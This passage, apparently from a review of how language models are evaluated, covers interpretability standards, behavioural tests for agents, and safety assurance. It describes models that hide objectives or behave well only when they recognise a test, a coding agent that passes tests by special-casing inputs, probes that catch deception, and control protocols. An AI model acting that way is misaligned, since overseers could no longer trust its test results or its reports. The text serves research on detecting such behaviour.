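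In one of their examples, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose a neuron causes the masculine form, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to the person's gender, which might be harmless. Both readings fit all the training data, so repeating the experiment on that data would not distinguish them. A sentence about a woman who is a doctor would, because the neuron should be active if it responds to the profession and inactive if it responds to gender.

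They rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Family | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

No family meets all three standards. Concept bottleneck models must pass their reasoning through a set of expert-labelled concepts. "Attention" here means treating a model's attention weights as an explanation.

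The verdict counts less against mechanistic evaluation than it seems to, because the table leaves out interchange interventions and circuits. Lee and colleagues criticise causal methods in general, but most of their evidence concerns steering with sparse autoencoders. The standards also fit individual claims better than families of methods. For instance, the recall study made falsifiable claims, since each hypothesis predicted recovery at a different position. Its finding about Mamba mostly held across widths, with one clear exception, but the prediction that induction would generalise better was wrong. A study can meet a standard with one claim and miss it with another, so readers should apply the standards to the specific claim they intend to rely on.

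### When a behavioural test is enough

Often the client doesn't need to know the mechanism. If the question is whether a model will keep working on longer inputs or in another language, the evaluator can test it on those directly. A contrast set is usually enough to check for a suspected shortcut. Its test items differ slightly from ordinary ones but have different right answers, like the sentences with subject and object exchanged. Transfer tests check for deeper knowledge by giving a model a new task that should be easy if it has learned how some part of the world works, and hard if it has learned only surface patterns.

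*Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* argues for behavioural tests of agents, meaning models that act over many steps. Manuel Cherep, Nikhil Singh and Pattie Maes start from the same problem as mechanistic evaluation. If two agents $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ have the same score $M$ but differ in a property $\phi$ that we care about, then $M$ does not identify $\phi$. A good behavioural test adds a second measure, based on what the agents do during the task, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs.

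For example, two coding agents may both make all the tests pass, one by fixing the bug and the other by writing special cases for the test inputs. Anyone can see this difference by reading the code, without examining the models' internals.

Their best evidence comes from robotics. A simple controller that repeats a fixed rhythm can compete with learned walking policies on standard benchmarks. When researchers add noise to the sensors, the learned policies get much worse, but the simple controller keeps working because it doesn't use the sensors. In another study, researchers intercepted a web shop's pages and changed prices, ratings and other details one at a time. The shopping agents were far more sensitive to all of these changes than people are. Like an activation swap, this controlled intervention supports a causal conclusion, but it changes the environment and doesn't require access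 to the model's weights.

Behavioural tests currently have their clearest advantage in evaluating agents. Nearly all mechanistic comparisons so far concern a single answer to a short prompt, and Cherep and colleagues point out that internal findings are difficult to translate into descriptions that hold across environments. The weakness of their definition is that an evaluator can seldom know whether a test satisfies it, because someone has to suspect the property first, as the designers of HANS did.

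### Access, cost and gaming

An intervention requires access to the model's activations, and in practice to its weights, so much of the research uses Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia, whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders need the developer's permission to intervene on a closed model.

The compute needed depends mostly on the method. Mueller and colleagues found exact interventions impractical in larger models, whereas attribution patching needs only a few runs regardless of the number of connections. Integrated gradients over inputs needs five runs, one for each step. The version over activations needs five runs per layer, or 160 for Llama-3.1 8B. None of this is expensive for a large AI company. The larger expense is the skilled people needed to write the hypotheses, build the input pairs and interpret the exceptions.

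A harder problem arises if developers start training towards the score. InterpBench shows that this is possible, since its designers trained its models to reach an IIA of 100%. That training was honest and the score is accurate. But careless or dishonest training could go wrong, as the network that computes $3x+2$ shows. Training only the components named in the hypothesis can produce a perfect score there while other components still influence the answer. An auditor should therefore choose some of the intervention sites, including sites outside the claimed mechanism, and keep the input pairs secret until the model is final.

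### Use in safety assessment

People most want evidence from inside a model when they are assessing safety, because a model might behave well only while someone is testing it. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) review 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and argue that many of them call for assurances that behavioural tests can't provide, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as a model without that objective.

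They limit this argument to claims that something is absent. Behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, or to measure its bias or robustness. They name Singapore's AI Verify framework as a good example, because much of it consists of specific claims that an outsider can check. They rate California's SB-53 lower. It requires developers to provide information about catastrophic risks, but not the independent safety determinations that an earlier, vetoed bill would have required.

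Some results suggest that internal evidence can help. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. In another, several teams tried to uncover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model, and the teams with interpretability tools and access to the data clearly did better than the team without that access. Access to the data may have made much of the difference, so this result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks.

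When deception is rare, a 1% false alarm rate also means that most flagged responses are honest. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would flag at least 95 of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses. This is acceptable for choosing what to investigate further, but not for declaring a model deceptive or safe.

Seth and Sankarapu answer five objections. One is that better behavioural tests and structured safety arguments would be enough, as they are in aviation. They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and nothing comparable limits an AI system. Another is that interpretability is too immature. They reply that they propose a voluntary trial, not a legal requirement. A third is that the real problem is access. They agree that access matters, but the access developers now grant is mostly to the model's behaviour.

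A fourth objection is that developers could instead use control protocols, which are deployment rules that limit the damage even if a model has bad intentions. The reply is that such protocols don't establish whether the model has bad intentions, which is the legal question under some laws. That is true, but a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm might reasonably prefer the control protocol and change the legal question.

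They consider the fifth objection the strongest. Mechanistic evidence might be just as fragile as behavioural evidence, and its technical appearance might make people trust it more. Their answer is to require three kinds of evidence for the same claim:

1. A probe on the model's activations predicts when the safe behaviour will occur. It must reach an AUC-ROC of at least 0.95 on held-out scenarios.
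2. Activation patching identifies components whose ablation makes the behaviour fail, with an effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations.
3. A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during that training.

An independent verifier would rerun all three in a secure computing environment, to keep the weights secret, and would publish the result, even a failed one. The verifier would have a fixed budget, such as one day on a single high-end GPU. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and small-scale patching are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They don't expect full patching of models with more than 405 billion parameters, or comparisons that need the model from before safety training, to be practical yet.

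The three kinds of evidence are less independent than they seem. A developer could use safety training to create a representation that is easy to probe but plays no part in refusing dangerous requests. That representation would pass the first and third tests and fail only the second, patching, so the patching result should count the most.

The trial also excludes the general claim that a model has no hidden objectives, which was the reason for wanting internal evidence, because nobody can decide that claim on a set of test cases. The example claim is that a model reliably refuses to help someone make biological weapons, and an evaluator can check that by asking the model. The trial could still usefully show whether outsiders can reproduce mechanistic findings at all.

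Interventions could more directly address one part of the harder problem, which is that a model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which models distinguished tests from real use. If researchers can find the direction in which a model represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and run the safety tests again. A rise in misconduct would suggest that the earlier good conduct depended on recognising the test. Researchers would also need to check that suppressing random directions by the same amount doesn't increase misconduct, and that the model still performs normally on unrelated tasks. If the model continued to behave well, that would be weaker evidence that its conduct didn't depend on recognising the test, because it may represent the same information somewhere else.
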